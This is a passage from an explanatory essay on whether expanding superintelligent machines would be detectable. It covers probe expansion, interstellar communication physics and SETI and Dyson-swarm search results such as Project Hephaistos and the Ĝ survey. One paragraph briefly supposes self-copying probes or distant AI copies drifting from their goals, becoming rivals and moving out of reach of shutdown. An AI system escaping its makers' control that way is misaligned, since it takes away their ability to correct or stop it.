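Hanson and colleagues' main evidence for loud civilisations is that humanity seems to have appeared early. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so if their planets can support intelligent life, most of it should arise in the distant future. Loud civilisations would explain why humans exist now, because they would fill the universe and prevent later civilisations from arising. Humanity's early appearance is less puzzling if planets of small stars are usually uninhabitable, which Corbet considers likely because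 such stars produce violent flares. Hanson and colleagues calculate that shorter habitable periods remove the puzzle only if evolution also needed fewer than three of the unlikely steps.

The physicist S. Jay Olson had published a related model in 2015. He treated expanding civilisations like bubbles of steam in boiling water, which appear at random places, grow and merge. His main inputs were also how often civilisations appear and how fast they spread, and he tried values across several orders of magnitude because both are unknown. The geometry of these models is sound, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence would want to expand or could travel so fast.

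### The case for modest technology

Corbet doubts that anyone expands on this scale. He proposes that the galaxy contains a moderate number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, whose technology has levelled off somewhat above ours. They could not build a Dyson swarm or would have no use for one. He calls this idea "radical mundanity", and a single confirmed swarm would refute it.

His evidence for a limit comes mostly from recent human history. A study he cites found that scientific papers and patents have become less likely to change the direction of their fields. Improvement in the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers has slowed, and energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. He thinks solving the remaining puzzles of physics, such as the nature of dark matter, might not lead to new technology. He also thinks if artificial intelligence improves explosively, the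 effects will be much greater in the virtual world than in the physical one.

These trends are weak evidence about a superintelligence. The leading AI supercomputers have recently grown very quickly in speed and power consumption, so a slowdown in one list of machines does not represent computing as a whole. Energy use per person is a poor guide to a system whose energy use does not depend on the number of people. Much of what Armstrong and Sandberg propose also relies on known physics rather than new discoveries. But a machine can obey the laws of physics and still be impossible to build in practice, and nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself from raw rock.

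Unlike most explanations for an empty sky, a technological limit set by the laws of nature would apply to every civilisation and every machine, whatever its goals. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that such a limit could exist, perhaps on automation or on how long a machine can keep working, but they see no theoretical reason to expect one.

Corbet's argument about motives is easier to challenge. He assumes that explorers would mainly gain knowledge, since hardly anything would be worth carrying home. He suggests that after meeting about 100 similar civilisations, they would find the next one too dull to justify the risk. In his simple model, probes spreading at a thousandth of the speed of light would meet that many in about 1.9 million years, by which time they would be 1,800 light-years from home. With 100,000 civilisations in the galaxy, each would explore about 0.1 per cent of it.

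Corbet acknowledges that the weakest part of his case may be that it requires every civilisation to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg list several reasons why one might not, including a subgroup that wants to escape its rulers and a government that sends probes everywhere to prevent such an escape. Boredom would also not matter to a machine that valued computing wherever it happened. Each new star would give it more power, however familiar the planets looked, and it would not need anything sent back.

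Fear may be a stronger reason to stay at home. Corbet points out that self-copying probes could become dangerous to their makers, and a superintelligence might worry that distant copies of itself would change their goals and become rivals. Ivliev replies that a careful civilisation would allow only slow, controlled copying and would keep the ability to shut down every installation. Distance limits that control, since an order to stop would take a century to reach a probe 100 light-years away. Armstrong and Sandberg's method of launching most probes directly from home would also reduce the risk, because two or three generations of copying allow fewer errors than thousands.

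Practical limits could also stop an expansion without any general decision to end it. Ivliev describes a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis in which probes have a limited range and some settlements never send out more. If each settlement founds fewer than one other on average, the expansion dies out. With a higher average it can continue, but it may still leave large empty regions, and the Sun could be in one of them. This explanation is less suited to a superintelligence whose copies all keep the same goal than to colonies that make their own choices, because copies that agreed to expand would be unlikely to stop for different reasons.

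## Communication between the parts of the system

Computers on panels around a star, or in installations around many stars, form a single system only if they exchange information. Premise 4 is that they must do this and that some of the signal escapes. Whether anyone else could detect the signal depends largely on its intended recipient.

A beacon is for anyone able to receive it, so its sender makes it easy to find. A targeted beam is for one known receiver, and other observers can detect it only from within its path. Leakage is radiation that escapes from technology with some other purpose, such as mobile phone masts. Vidal and colleagues note that continuous broadcasting takes enormous resources, and consider a method more promising if it carries more bits for the same energy. A machine exchanging data among its own parts would not need a beacon, although it might build one for another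 reason, such as to frighten off rivals. Premise 4 must therefore depend on leakage and on stray radiation from targeted beams.

### How distance slows a large machine

No signal travels faster than light, so the larger a machine is, the longer messages take to cross it. The table shows this delay and the number of steps a processor running at a billion steps a second would complete in that time.

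| Distance | Example | One-way delay | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | Across a circuit board | 1 nanosecond | 1 |
| 1 km | Across a large data centre | 3.3 microseconds | 3,300 |
| 20,000 km | Halfway round Earth | 0.07 seconds | 7 × 10⁷ |
| 2 au | Across Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 10¹² |
| 1,100 au | Across a cold halo | 6.4 days | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 parsec (3.26 light-years) | From a massive black hole to a distant swarm | 3.3 years | 10¹⁷ |

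A mind that worked a thousand times faster than a human brain would do a week's thinking during a delay of ten minutes.

A designer could shorten the delay by packing the hardware into a single ring of low orbits. Curtis and colleagues point out that such a ring would catch less light, so the machine would have less power. Alternatively, the outer panels could beam their energy to a compact core, which would need aggressive cooling to carry its heat out to radiators. These beams would probably carry far more energy than the machine's messages, so their stray light might be easier to detect.

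### Local computing and rare synchronisation

Researchers at a workshop described by Curtis and colleagues concluded that a very large machine should do as much work as possible near each computer and combine the results only when it has to. Fast controllers beside the collectors would handle immediate matters, a few coordinators would manage each ring of orbits, and a much slower layer would connect the whole system and could set goals for the faster layers.

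Some existing methods suit this arrangement. In an evolutionary algorithm, many sites test solutions independently, keep the best, and occasionally swap them, perhaps when their orbits bring them close together. If one site fails, the others continue. In a mixture of experts, each specialised program handles one kind of problem and rarely needs to exchange information with the others. Curtis and colleagues think this second method is a poor choice for a designer who wants a single coherent mind.

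Orbital motion complicates communication because neighbouring computers drift apart. Each computer could pass its data to the one behind it, so that the data stayed in the same place while the hardware moved past. But the constant transmissions would use a significant share of the machine's power.

These proposals came out of two days of discussion among about 25 people, who have not yet built the simulator that would test them. The delays are certain, but the amount of communication depends on the task. Suppose a million sites divide the search for a mathematical proof. Each needs a statement of the problem and its share of the search, and only a site that finds a proof needs to send back anything important. The system could compute for years while sending almost nothing. A machine that had to respond as a whole to changing events would send far more. An observer therefore cannot predict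 a machine's signals from its computing power.

However, loose organisation might make a machine easier to detect. Curtis and colleagues suggest that one part of a divided system could broadcast its location against the wishes of the rest.

### Couriers and beams

A machine can also move data by storing it on a physical medium and transporting the medium to its destination. Companies sometimes ship drives by road because a lorry full of them can deliver more data per day than a cable.

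The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information without errors:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the signal occupies) in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power at the receiver. A channel 1 gigahertz wide carries 1 gigabit a second if signal and noise are equally strong, and 4 gigabits a second if the signal is 15 times as strong. Sending the contents of a 10-terabyte drive, which holds 8 × 10¹³ bits, takes about 22 hours at the lower rate and under 6 hours at the higher one.

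Curtis and colleagues assume that a courier takes about one orbit to deliver its load. The courier and the beam then take equally long when the amount of data is

I = C × 2π√(R³/GM),

where R is the radius of the orbit, G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass at the centre. At 1 parsec from a black hole of 10 million solar masses, an orbit takes about 30,000 years. A beam carrying 4 gigabits a second would deliver about half a zettabyte (5 × 10²⁰ bytes) in that time, close to the break-even point of roughly 1 zettabyte that Curtis and colleagues give. Around the Sun at Earth's distance, where an orbit takes a year, the same beam would deliver 16 petabytes. That would fill about 1,600 ten-terabyte drives, weighing roughly a tonne.

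The comparison depends heavily on the assumed bandwidth of one gigahertz, which is very little for a laser. Light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre has a frequency of 3 × 10¹⁴ hertz. A link that used 1 per cent of this as bandwidth would carry 3,000 times as much data at the same signal-to-noise ratio, so a courier would need to carry 3,000 times as much to match it. Couriers are also too slow for urgent messages. Around the black hole, the beam's first bits would arrive after 3.3 years and the courier's after tens of thousands of years. Curtis and colleagues therefore suggest that a machine might send short, urgent messages by beam and bulk data by courier.

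A courier that carries data without transmitting would be very hard to find. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Earth Detecting Earth* that even the radar of the former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico could not have detected a reflective balloon 41 metres across from beyond 0.145 au, about half the shortest distance between Earth and Venus.

### Why an efficient link is hard to overhear

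A beam spreads as it travels, at an angle in radians roughly equal to its wavelength divided by the diameter of the transmitter, so short wavelengths and large transmitters give narrow beams. NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large dishes that communicates with distant spacecraft, produces radio beams as narrow as 0.038 degrees. A laser with a wavelength of 1 micrometre and a 1-metre mirror produces a beam about 700 times narrower. After travelling the distance from the Sun to Earth, the laser beam would be 145 kilometres wide, and at the nearest star it would be about a quarter of an astronomical unit wide. It would cover only one part in 17 trillion of the sky, so an observer in a random direction would almost certainly miss it.

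Links between close neighbours would leak even less. A laser beam 1 metre wide hardly spreads over the first few hundred kilometres, so a slightly larger mirror could catch nearly all of it. A designer would also have reason to keep most traffic local, because signals take longer to travel between distant parts.

A very large swarm might have so many long-distance links that some would always point at any given observer. Suppose a complete swarm around the Sun at 300 K consisted of panels of 1 square kilometre, each sending a 1-watt laser beam across the swarm in a random direction. Of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ beams, about 50,000 would point towards any given observer at any moment if other panels did not block them. The lasers would emit about 8 × 10¹⁷ watts in total, or two billionths of the swarm's waste heat. Premise 4 would be true of this machine, but an astronomer would be much more likely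 to notice its heat.

Saving energy also makes signals harder to overhear. Lacki points out that raising the signal-to-noise ratio far above 1 wastes power, because the data rate rises only with its logarithm. For a radio receiver whose noise is thermal, the energy it must receive per bit is

kT × s/log₂(1 + s),

where s is the signal-to-noise ratio and T the temperature of the receiver. At s = 1,000 each bit takes about 100 kT. At s = 1 it takes kT, and as s approaches zero the figure falls to kT ln 2, the same as the Landauer limit for erasing a bit. A designer with plenty of bandwidth would therefore spread a weak signal over many frequencies, so that it was no stronger than the noise even at the intended receiver.

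### A message that looks like heat

A perfectly efficient stream of data looks random to anyone without the code. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, showed that a channel carries the most information when every possible message is equally likely. Any regularity lets a receiver predict part of a message, and the predictable part wastes capacity.

Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extended this result to light and radio waves. They imagined a tube with perfectly reflecting walls, in which the sender can set up any arrangement of photons, each standing for a different message. The sender opens one end, and the photons travel to a receiver. They then asked which mix of arrangements conveys the most information if the average energy per message is fixed.

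Shannon's formula for information has the same form as the formula for entropy, so maximising one is the same problem as maximising the other. Physicists already knew the answer for photons. The average number of photons of energy E in each possible state is

1/(e^(E/kT) − 1),

which is the distribution inside a hot oven. An optimally coded message therefore has the spectrum of a black body, and a receiver without the code cannot distinguish it from thermal radiation. Its apparent temperature depends on the power P of the transmission, the areas of the transmitter and receiver, and the distance d between them:

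T⁴ = (15h³c²/2π⁴k⁴) × d²P/(AₜAᵣ).

A message sent with 1 watt between two antennas of 1 square metre each, 1 metre apart, carries 1.6 × 10²¹ bits a second and looks like the radiation from a body at 86 K.

The result rests on demanding assumptions. The channel has no noise, and the sender maximises only information per unit of energy, regardless of equipment cost. The receiver must also measure each photon's energy, polarisation, arrival time and exact direction. Resolving direction over long distances takes enormous antennas. By the formula above, a 1-watt message sent across 1 au would look like a body at 300 K only if each antenna had an area of about 12,000 square kilometres. Lachmann and colleagues describe their argument as a thought experiment and do not show how to build such a link.

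Most receivers cannot read information from the direction of photons. For these receivers, the best message has the spectrum of a black body in a world with only one dimension, which an astronomer could easily distinguish from ordinary heat. At low frequencies, halving the frequency cuts the brightness of an ordinary black body to a quarter but barely changes the brightness of a one-dimensional one. The one-dimensional spectrum is also best for a broadcast, where the sender does not know where the receivers are.

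Even a perfect code hides only the content of a message. An observer in the beam still receives its power and can measure where it comes from, and a warm glow with no visible warm object at its source would be odd. The proof also assumes that the transmission has constant average strength, whereas a link between two orbiting machines might switch on only when they came into view of each other. According to Vidal and colleagues, the timing of a signal can reveal its source's orbital motion. Practical links also tend to include regular markers that help the receiver keep time, which would be visible as patterns.

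### How far away Earth's transmissions are detectable

Sheikh and colleagues asked how far away humanity's instruments could detect a copy of present-day Earth. For radio, they assumed an hour's observation with the Square Kilometre Array, a telescope under construction in South Africa, combined with an existing array there. Other emissions required different telescopes and longer observations.

| What the observer detects | Greatest distance (light-years) |
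|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |
| Deep Space Network transmissions | 65 |
| Laser link to a spacecraft | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| *Voyager* spacecraft's transmitter | 0.97 |
| City lights | 0.036 |
| Heat of a city | 0.0005 (30 au) |

An observer at the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, would need to look for a signal aimed into space or for pollution. The radar is easiest to detect because the Arecibo dish concentrated its power into a narrow beam. Along that beam it was as bright as a 20-terawatt transmitter radiating equally in all directions, which is called its effective power. For an effective power P, the greatest distance is

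d = √[P/(4π × 5 × N) × √(t/B)],

where N is the telescope's noise, t is the observing time, B is the bandwidth and 5 is the signal-to-noise ratio needed for a clear detection.

Sheikh and colleagues assumed that the radar signal was 0.01 hertz wide, as a pure tone can be. If the same power were spread over a million hertz, as it might be in a data link, the formula would give a range of 120 light-years instead of 12,000. Mobile networks are hard to detect partly because they use wide channels. For a channel 20 million hertz wide, the formula gives 0.8 light-years and Sheikh and colleagues list 4.0, both less than the distance to the nearest star.

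The figure of 65 light-years for the Deep Space Network is also doubtful, because it assumes an effective power of 965 megawatts. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025) describes a typical transmission of 20 kilowatts from a dish that concentrates it 21 million times, giving an effective power of 420 gigawatts. The paper's estimate is still shorter, about 23 light-years, because it assumes a signal 1,000 hertz wide and an older telescope. Using its effective power with Sheikh and colleagues' other assumptions would give about 1,700 light-years.

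An observer within range would also have to be in the beam to detect a transmission. Fan and colleagues found from 20 years of the network's schedules that its beams had covered about 15 per cent of the sky. Most transmissions went to spacecraft near other planets, so 79 per cent of the transmission time was directed within 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit. An observer who saw Mars pass almost directly in front of Earth would have had a 77 per cent chance of being in a beam at that moment. That is 400,000 times the average chance for an observer in a random direction, who would be in a beam for about one minute a year.

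The same reasoning applies to a machine whose parts all orbit in one plane. An observer in line with that plane would have the best chance of crossing its beams. Fan and colleagues expect laser links to follow the same geometry as radio links but to spill much less past the receiver, and a planet behind the receiver might block that spillover.

Earth's signals can be detected from much farther away than its heat. Sheikh and colleagues estimated the range for heat using Hong Kong, which by the highest published estimate is 10.5 degrees warmer than its surroundings. The James Webb Space Telescope could detect it from about 30 au, the distance of Neptune. The planetary radar could be detected from up to 25 million times as far away. It can also be detected from farther away than much more powerful sources of heat. Garrett calculated that existing surveys could detect a cold halo releasing 7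 × 10¹⁹ watts from up to 33 light-years away, whereas the radar used only about a million watts.

Heat reaches every observer continuously. As a machine grows, its heat increases in proportion to the power it uses, but the signals that reach an outsider may hardly increase. An observer is therefore more likely to detect a small machine by a strong beam that happens to point at them, while heat is a more dependable sign of a machine powered by a star. Curtis and colleagues likewise regard mid-infrared heat as the most robust sign of a very large machine.

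### Searches for radio signals and lasers

Decades of searches for artificial radio signals, mostly very narrow-band ones, have produced no confirmed detection. *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive* (Painter, Croft and colleagues, 2024) examined observations of 2,623 stars and concluded that fewer than 1 per cent have a transmitter that is aimed at Earth, operates in the frequencies covered, and is more than about a third as bright as the Arecibo radar.

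This is a useful limit on beacons, but it hardly constrains private links. A typical Deep Space Network transmission has only about 2 per cent of the radar's effective power, so the search would have missed it. Even a sensitive enough telescope would have to be observing at the right time. If all 2,623 stars had networks like ours, pointing in unrelated directions, the chance that any of them was illuminating Earth at a given moment would be about one in 200.

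A search can cover more targets by observing the whole sky at once. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes such a search at low radio frequencies, between 50 and 86 megahertz, which produced more than 3 million images from 30 seconds of data. Three candidates passed the first checks, but on closer inspection none behaved like a compact source in the sky. The wide view made the search less sensitive, so a transmitter 100 light-years away would have needed an effective power of about 110 terawatts to be detected, more than five times that of the Arecibo radar.

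Other astronomers are looking at much higher frequencies, where beams can be narrower. Mason, Garrett and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting High Frequency Radio SETI Searches using ALMA*, made the first such search with archived data from ALMA, an array of dishes in Chile. They examined two bands near 90.6 and 93.2 gigahertz in observations of four objects used to calibrate the telescope. They also counted the "stellar bycatch", the other stars that happened to lie in the same fields.

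*SETI Scientists Think Alien Signals Could Be Hiding in Old Telescope Data* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the team presented further work in July 2026 and had not found a confirmed signal. The new work uses a model of the galaxy to estimate how many uncatalogued stars each observation includes. According to *Millimetre/Sub-Millimetre SETI* (2026), star catalogues raise the number of stars covered about a hundredfold, and the model raises it another tenfold. A null result therefore applies to more stars, but many of the added stars are so distant that the search would have detected only a very powerful transmitter.

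Laser searches have also found nothing. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes LaserSETI, a project that has watched for flashes for ten years with a network of small cameras. The paper notes that searches have sampled only a limited part of the possible range of laser signals. Short pulses take less energy than a continuous beam, but a detector has to be observing when they arrive.

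An observer would not need to be in a beam to find leakage. *Millimetre/Sub-Millimetre SETI* estimates that radio leakage from a civilisation using about 10¹⁶ watts would deliver 33 microjanskys at 10 parsecs (33 light-years), where a microjansky is 10⁻³² watts per square metre per hertz. If that leakage were spread evenly over a gigahertz of bandwidth, it would total 4 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 4 per cent of the civilisation's power use. Earth's mobile networks leak about 4 gigawatts, or 0.02 per cent of humanity's power use. If the civilisation leaked that same share of its power, its leakage would be 200 times fainter.

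## What telescope searches have ruled out

An observer can look for waste heat without being in the path of a beam, so searching for it tests premise 5, that a machine's effects reach an observer and stand out from nature, more directly. Astronomers have searched around single stars and across whole galaxies since the 1980s but have not confirmed a case. How much this rules out depends on the machine's size and on how many natural objects look like it.

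### Measuring an infrared excess

A star or galaxy has an infrared excess if it emits more infrared light than expected from its visible light. To measure a star's excess, astronomers first record its brightness at visible and near-infrared wavelengths, where a swarm at 300 K emits almost nothing. They fit a standard stellar spectrum to these measurements, then compare the brightness it predicts at longer wavelengths with the brightness a telescope records. Waste heat should mostly appear in the mid-infrared, which Wright notes is best studied from above Earth's atmosphere. The searches have therefore relied on satellites, mainly IRAS, launched in 1983, and WISE, which mapped the whole sky in 2010 at wavelengths of 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometres.

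Even a small swarm can have a large effect at these wavelengths. Suppose a swarm at temperature T catches a fraction f of the light of a star at temperature T⋆. Its brightness at wavelength λ, as a multiple of the bare star's, is

1 − f + f × (T⋆/T)⁴ × (e^(b/T⋆) − 1)/(e^(b/T) − 1), where b = hc/λk.

At 12 micrometres, b is about 1,200 K, and for a Sun-like star with a swarm at 300 K the expression becomes 1 − f + 592f. A swarm that caught 1 per cent of the light (f = 0.01) would dim the star by 1 per cent at visible wavelengths, which nobody would notice, but would make it about seven times as bright at 12 micrometres. The increase is so large because a Sun-like star emits very little of its power at that wavelength.

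If astronomers could predict a star's own brightness at 12 micrometres to within 5 per cent, and counted only excesses at least three times that error, they could detect a swarm that caught about 0.025 per cent of the star's light. Around the Sun, such a swarm would collect about 10²³ watts, or 5 billion times humanity's power use. In practice, searches are much less sensitive because many natural objects also have an infrared excess.

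### Natural objects with a similar glow

Dust causes most of the confusion, a problem that Wright credits Dyson with foreseeing. The table lists the main natural sources and some clues for identifying them.

| Source | Origin of the infrared light | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| Young star | Dust left from the star's formation | Red light from hydrogen gas falling onto the star |
| Debris disc | Dust from colliding rocks or planets | Weak emission at long wavelengths |
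| Old giant star | Dust that the star has thrown off | The star's high luminosity and its spectrum |
| Galaxy forming many stars | Dust heated by young stars | Emission from carbon-rich molecules, and reddened light from gas |
| Active galactic nucleus | Dust heated by matter falling into a massive black hole | Radio waves or X-rays, and light concentrated at the galaxy's centre |
| Distant galaxy behind a star | Either of the two sources above | A slightly different position on the sky |

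A debris disc usually re-emits much less than 1 per cent of its star's light. Astronomers call a disc extreme if it re-emits more than about 1 per cent, and they think such discs form when planets or moons collide. An extreme disc is the hardest kind to distinguish from a swarm, since both can surround a mature star that looks normal at visible wavelengths.

### Searches around single stars

The early searches looked for nearly complete swarms. According to *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), Jugaku and Nishimura used IRAS data to examine 545 Sun-like stars within 82 light-years and found none. *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres* (Carrigan, 2008) extended the search to 96 per cent of the sky. IRAS had catalogued 250,000 sources, about 11,000 of which had spectra Carrigan could use. He looked for spectra as smooth as that of a black body between 100 and 600 K,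 then removed objects that resembled known kinds of dusty star. Very few candidates remained, and he considered even those ambiguous.

The instrument could have detected a complete sphere with the Sun's luminosity out to about 1,000 light-years, a region with a million Sun-like stars. A complete sphere around any of them should have appeared in the catalogue as a bright infrared source, so Carrigan did not have to inspect the stars one by one. A swarm that caught only a few per cent of its star's light would have been fainter and could have gone unnoticed at that distance.

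Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, added data from the European satellite *Gaia*, which measures the positions and distances of stars. Suazo and Zackrisson (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I*, compared *Gaia* and WISE measurements of about 270,000 stars within 330 light-years. They found that fewer than about 2 in 100,000, or about five stars in the sample, could have a swarm at 300 K that caught 90 per cent of the star's light.

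The limit is weaker for less complete swarms, which are harder to tell from dusty stars, and for more distant stars, which WISE detects less well. Of the 290 million stars sampled out to 16,000 light-years, up to 8 in 10,000, or 230,000 stars, could have a swarm that is 90 per cent complete without contradicting the data. The larger sample gives a weaker limit because astronomers know less about each star in it.

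In the project's second paper, published in 2024, Suazo and colleagues looked for individual candidates instead of an overall limit. They started with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years and selected those with excess light at both 12 and 22 micrometres but no obvious sign of youth. Seven M dwarfs remained, labelled A to G. If the excess came from swarms, the swarms would have temperatures of 100 to 300 K and emit 7 to 17 per cent of the total light.

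Later spectra showed no strong hydrogen emission, so the stars were probably not young. Extreme debris discs also seemed a poor explanation, because the only ones known around M dwarfs orbit stars that have this emission. The same spectroscopy programme produced three more candidates, H, I and J.

### Galaxies behind the candidates

In WISE images, a point of light spreads over about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A faint star and a distant galaxy 3 arcseconds apart therefore merge into one spot, and the galaxy's infrared light appears to come from the star.

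Within weeks of the announcement, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven stars, about 4.9 arcseconds from A, 0.4 from B and 5.0 from G. M dwarfs seldom emit steady radio waves that existing surveys can detect, but active galactic nuclei often do. Ren and colleagues suggested that the infrared light came from dust-obscured galaxies, in which thick dust hides a bright nucleus at visible wavelengths but glows strongly in the mid-infrared. Sharper radio images later showed that the source near G was an active nucleus more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and showed no radio emission from the star itself.

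Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked the other nine stars with existing images. Although WISE blurs a point of light, astronomers can locate the centre of the blur much more precisely, with an error of about

width of the blur/(2.355 × signal-to-noise ratio).

With a blur of 6.5 arcseconds and a signal ten times the noise, the error in the measured position is 0.28 arcseconds. If the 12-micrometre light is centred farther from the star than that, something else is probably producing it. Ren and colleagues first had to correct for the stars' motion, because WISE observed them in 2010 and *Gaia*'s positions are for 2016. The fastest had moved about half an arcsecond. They found significant contamination for B and C but no obvious sign of it for D and I.

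The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), whose images are much sharper than those from WISE, took images and spectra of the stars D and E in July and September 2025. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that each star has a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away in the sky. Spectral lines in the infrared light have the large redshifts of very distant objects, so the light cannot come from anything orbiting the stars.

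The images also show why WISE data were misleading. Star D provides about 80 per cent of the combined light of the star and galaxy at 5.6 micrometres, but only about 10 per cent at 10 micrometres and 2 per cent at 15. A swarm at 180 K would lie within about 1 au of such a dim star. At more than 650 light-years, it would look less than about 0.01 arcseconds wide, so even JWST would show the star and swarm as a single point. Wherever Zackrisson and colleagues could separate the star's light from the galaxy's, its brightness matched that of an ordinary star.

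| Candidate | Evidence for a background source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radio source 4.9 arcseconds away | Suggestive |
| B | Radio source 0.4 arcseconds away | Strong |
| C | Near-infrared object 3.6 arcseconds away | Strong |
| D, E | Galaxies about 1 arcsecond away in JWST images | Conclusive |
| F, H, J | Marginal signs in archival data | Weak |
| G | Active galactic nucleus about 5 arcseconds away | Very strong |
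| I | No obvious sign | None |

Background galaxies therefore explain at least five of the original seven candidates. These include star D, even though the archival check had found nothing obviously wrong with it, so the similar lack of evidence against star I is a poor reason to think that star I has a swarm.

Suazo and colleagues had expected only two or three of their stars to line up by chance with a background galaxy. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and about 200,000 of their stars had a WISE detection at both 12 and 22 micrometres. But some of those stars may have been detected at both wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them made them appear bright enough. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, since many of the galaxies would also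 have been visible in ordinary images, and the search would have rejected the stars in front of them.

It is less certain that there are enough dust-obscured galaxies to account for every candidate. In 2024, Ren and colleagues concluded that a density of 9 × 10⁻⁶ per square arcsecond was probably sufficient. That density would put a galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds of about 1,500 of the 5 million stars, far more than the seven needed, so either most of these galaxies are too faint to matter or the figure is much too high. Zackrisson and colleagues calculate that seven alignments would require between 0.5 and 6 galaxies per square degree, depending on how close they have to be. Surveys have counted only about 0.03 per square degree, but those galaxies were brighter than the ones near most of the candidates. If the number rises tenfold for galaxies about 2.5 times as faint, which Zackrisson and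 colleagues think is reasonable, the density reaches about 0.3, still below the minimum of 0.5.

A search that keeps the seven strangest objects out of 5 million will tend to find one-in-a-million coincidences. Sharper images can rule these out, but no sharper mid-infrared images cover the whole sky, so astronomers have to check candidates individually. Explaining all the candidates does not prove that none of the 5 million stars has a swarm. The selection also discarded stars that looked young or dusty, so it would have missed a swarm around one of those.

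### Searches of whole galaxies

One measurement of a galaxy's waste heat can test whether machines have spread through all of its billions of stars. It can detect them only if they have spread that widely, because a complete swarm around one star would emit about a hundred-billionth of the waste heat of a fully occupied galaxy.

One method is to look for missing starlight, which requires no infrared measurements. A spiral galaxy's rotation speed indicates its mass, which can be used to predict its brightness. A galaxy whose inhabitants captured most of its starlight would therefore look too faint for its speed. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* reports that James Annis examined 137 galaxies in 1999, using this relation and a similar one for elliptical galaxies, and found none missing more than 75 per cent of its light. A 2015 search that also looked for infrared emission found no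 good candidates. It set a tentative upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the share of nearby galaxies whose starlight is almost entirely captured.

The Ĝ survey, or G-HAT, used WISE to look for waste heat. In 2015, Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies and selected those with unusual infrared colours (the ratios of their brightness at different WISE wavelengths). They found some galaxies that were surprisingly bright in the mid-infrared but no convincing sign of technology. Galaxies with rapid star formation or active nuclei have the same colours as a galaxy with half its starlight converted to heat at 300 K, so the survey could set limits only for swarms that captured more than about 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight.

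Huang and colleagues, in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026), obtained limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent for about 20,000 galaxies by a simpler method. They treated all of a galaxy's light at 12 or 22 micrometres as possible waste heat, which gives an upper limit on the waste heat present. The method cannot detect a swarm because it does not separate artificial heat from the heat of dust. To calculate the percentages, they assumed that each galaxy has as much starlight as the Milky Way. They also excluded galaxies that look like active nuclei or starbursts, where a swarm would be hardest to recognise.

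Wright and colleagues raise these objections in the fifth paper of the Ĝ series, a 2026 study led by Olivia Curtis that models each galaxy separately. They took 129 nearby galaxies with brightness measurements in 24 bands, from the far ultraviolet to a wavelength of 24 micrometres. For each galaxy, they fitted a model of its stars, gas, dust and central black hole, then refitted it with a swarm added. The visible and ultraviolet light shows how many stars there are to heat the dust, so the model can predict how much infrared light the dust should emit. The model also allows for the starlight that a swarm would catch before it reached the dust.

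Adding a swarm gives the model two more adjustable quantities, the covering fraction and the temperature, and extra quantities nearly always improve a fit. Wright and colleagues therefore compared the two versions by a standard score,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable quantities, n the number of bands and L the probability of the data under the best-fitting version. A lower score is better. With 24 bands, the two extra quantities add 6.4 to the score. Wright and colleagues counted a detection only if the version with a swarm still scored at least 8 points lower. The data then had to be about 1,300 times as probable with a swarm as without one.

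None of the 129 galaxies passed this test. To find out what they could have detected, Wright and colleagues added artificial swarms at 300 K to the data for every galaxy, at ten covering fractions from 1 to 50 per cent, and repeated the analysis. In half of the elliptical galaxies, they recovered swarms that caught 4 to 5 per cent of the light. Spiral galaxies are dustier and still forming stars, so a swarm there had to catch about 20 per cent of the light to be recovered.

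These tests turn the lack of detections into a limit on how common swarms are. Suppose a fraction F of galaxies have swarms of a given size, and the method would detect them in N of the galaxies studied. The chance of finding none is (1 − F)^N. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest F that is consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For large N this is close to 3/N, the rule that Huang and colleagues used.

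| Share of starlight caught | Galaxies where the method finds an artificial swarm | Upper limit on galaxies with such swarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 of 129 | 14.6% |
| 10% | 28 of 129 | 10.1% |
| 25% | 112 of 129 | 2.6% |

At most 2.6 per cent of galaxies could therefore have swarms that catch a quarter of their starlight, if the 129 are typical. The limits can be much tighter for single galaxies. In half of 29 quiet elliptical and similar galaxies without a dominant active nucleus, swarms warmer than 100 K could catch no more than about 0.3 per cent of the galaxy's light. But in a few galaxies with dusty active nuclei, the data allow swarms to catch as much as 50 to 70 per cent.

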